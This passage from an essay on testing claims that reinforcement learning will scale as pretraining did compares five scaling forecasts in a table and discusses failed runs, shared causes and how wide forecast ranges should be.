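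Excluding runs is often reasonable, provided the researchers state the rule and show the results without it. Khatri and colleagues left out the start of their longest run, but they also refitted the curve to other stretches, including the whole run. The estimated ceiling stayed between 64.5% and 65.5%.

Scaling claims are also easier to judge when failed runs are reported. Suppose a laboratory tries ten recipes, eight become unstable, and the other two follow their curves closely. If it publishes only those two, readers will think that reinforcement learning curves nearly always hold. Someone about to train with an eleventh recipe needs to know that eight of the first ten failed. Khatri and colleagues did disclose their unstable recipes.

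### Evidence of a shared cause

Applying a scaling law to a new training method requires more than good data about the old one, however many of the other tests that data passes. The best evidence that the same cause shapes scaling under both methods comes from varying that cause and checking whether the scaling curve changes as expected. Jones came close to this in the board game Hex by varying the board size.

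A similar experiment is possible for RLVR. If smooth progress comes from averaging over many tasks, as O'Neill suggested, the slope should depend on how difficulty is distributed across those tasks. Researchers could build two collections of problems with different distributions of difficulty, use the theory to predict the slope for each, and then train a model on each with the same recipe. If the predictions held, researchers would have reason to expect a particular slope on a third collection before training on it. If they failed, the fact that pretraining and reinforcement learning both average over many things would no longer strongly support a shared law.

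### Five claims compared

The table applies the tests to five claims about scaling. The first three are forecasts within one setup, so they need no shared cause.

| Test | GPT-4's final loss | The 100,000 GPU-hour run | The 10¹⁹ FLOP game agents | Ord's factor of a million | "Reinforcement learning will scale as pretraining did" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, recipe and range | Measure only | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
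| Data from the method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Larger runs held out | Yes | Partly, the second half of the same run | Yes | No | No |
| Modest distance | Unknown | Yes, 2 times | Borderline, 100 times from a hundredfold range | No, a million times | No distance given |
| Rival curves | None reported | Yes | No, only rival measures | No | No |
| Error range and reproducible fit | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
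| Failed and excluded runs | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Unknown, since OpenAI chose the charts | None cited |
| Shared cause | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed but not shown | Needed but not shown |

The number of tests a claim passes does not measure how well supported it is. GPT-4's forecast fails or leaves open most of the tests, but it passes the hardest one because OpenAI made it before the training run finished. OpenAI could have made the claim easier to check, without revealing the training recipe, by publishing the forecast and its error range before the run ended.

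The forecast for the 100,000 GPU-hour run was the most accurate in the table, but its held-out stretch was easy to predict, and its error margin comes from three repeats of a smaller setup rather than of the long run. The forecasts for the game agents faced a harder test and had larger errors. Zheng and colleagues repeated each configuration ten times and published their constants, but gave the forecast Elo as a single number. They also compared two measures using the same straight-line form, and did not check whether a curve that flattens would have predicted the largest Craftax run better.

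Ord's estimate is better supported than the slogan in the last column because it uses real reinforcement learning curves for one of its two exchange rates. The tests support Ord's own description of the result as an educated guess. Others who quote the factor of a million as if someone had measured it are claiming more than the tests support.

The slogan is too vague to test. A laboratory could replace it with a claim such as "with this recipe, the pass rate on these 1,000 programming tasks will rise from 40% to between 50% and 58% when we use ten times the compute". If that claim is wrong, a single run could show it.

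A well-supported claim can also lose its support when someone applies it more broadly. Khatri and colleagues have good evidence about one recipe on mathematics problems. Anyone who cites their curve as evidence about agents that do office work is transferring the result to a new setting, and has to show that the two settings share a cause, which the original claim didn't require.

### Forecasting before the data exist

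Forecasters can object that these tests can't be finished in time to inform decisions. A company orders chips years before it trains a model on them, and a government needs time to write rules and hire staff. Both have to act before anyone can run the large experiments, fit the rival curves and publish the failures. On this view, an imperfect analogy with pretraining is better than nothing.

The objection is right that people have to act on weak evidence, and a claim that fails a test may still be true. Failing limits how precise a forecast the claim can support. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability requires a gain of 20 points on an index, and that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds between 2 and 10 points. The capability then requires between two and ten such increases, which would take 4 to 20 years if compute grows tenfold every two years.

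That forecast covers a wide range of dates but is still useful. A government that needs three years to set up a testing programme has reason to start now, because the capability could arrive soon after the programme is ready. A company whose loan falls due in five years has reason not to stake its survival on the early date. Both can decide without a best guess of exactly seven years, which the evidence wouldn't support.

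The forecaster can use the tests that the claim fails to set the range of the forecast. If nobody has distinguished between the rival curves, the range should cover every curve that fits the data. In the example with three curves, the forecast at 100 times the midpoint should run from 73% to 85%, plus an allowance for noise. If the data come from a different method, the range has to be wider still.

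A forecast can also be too wide to test, since a range that covers every possible outcome is never wrong. Attaching probabilities prevents this. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges for twenty capabilities, about sixteen outcomes should fall inside them. If only eight do, the ranges were too narrow, whatever the reasoning behind them. If all twenty fall near the middle, the forecaster could have given narrower ranges.
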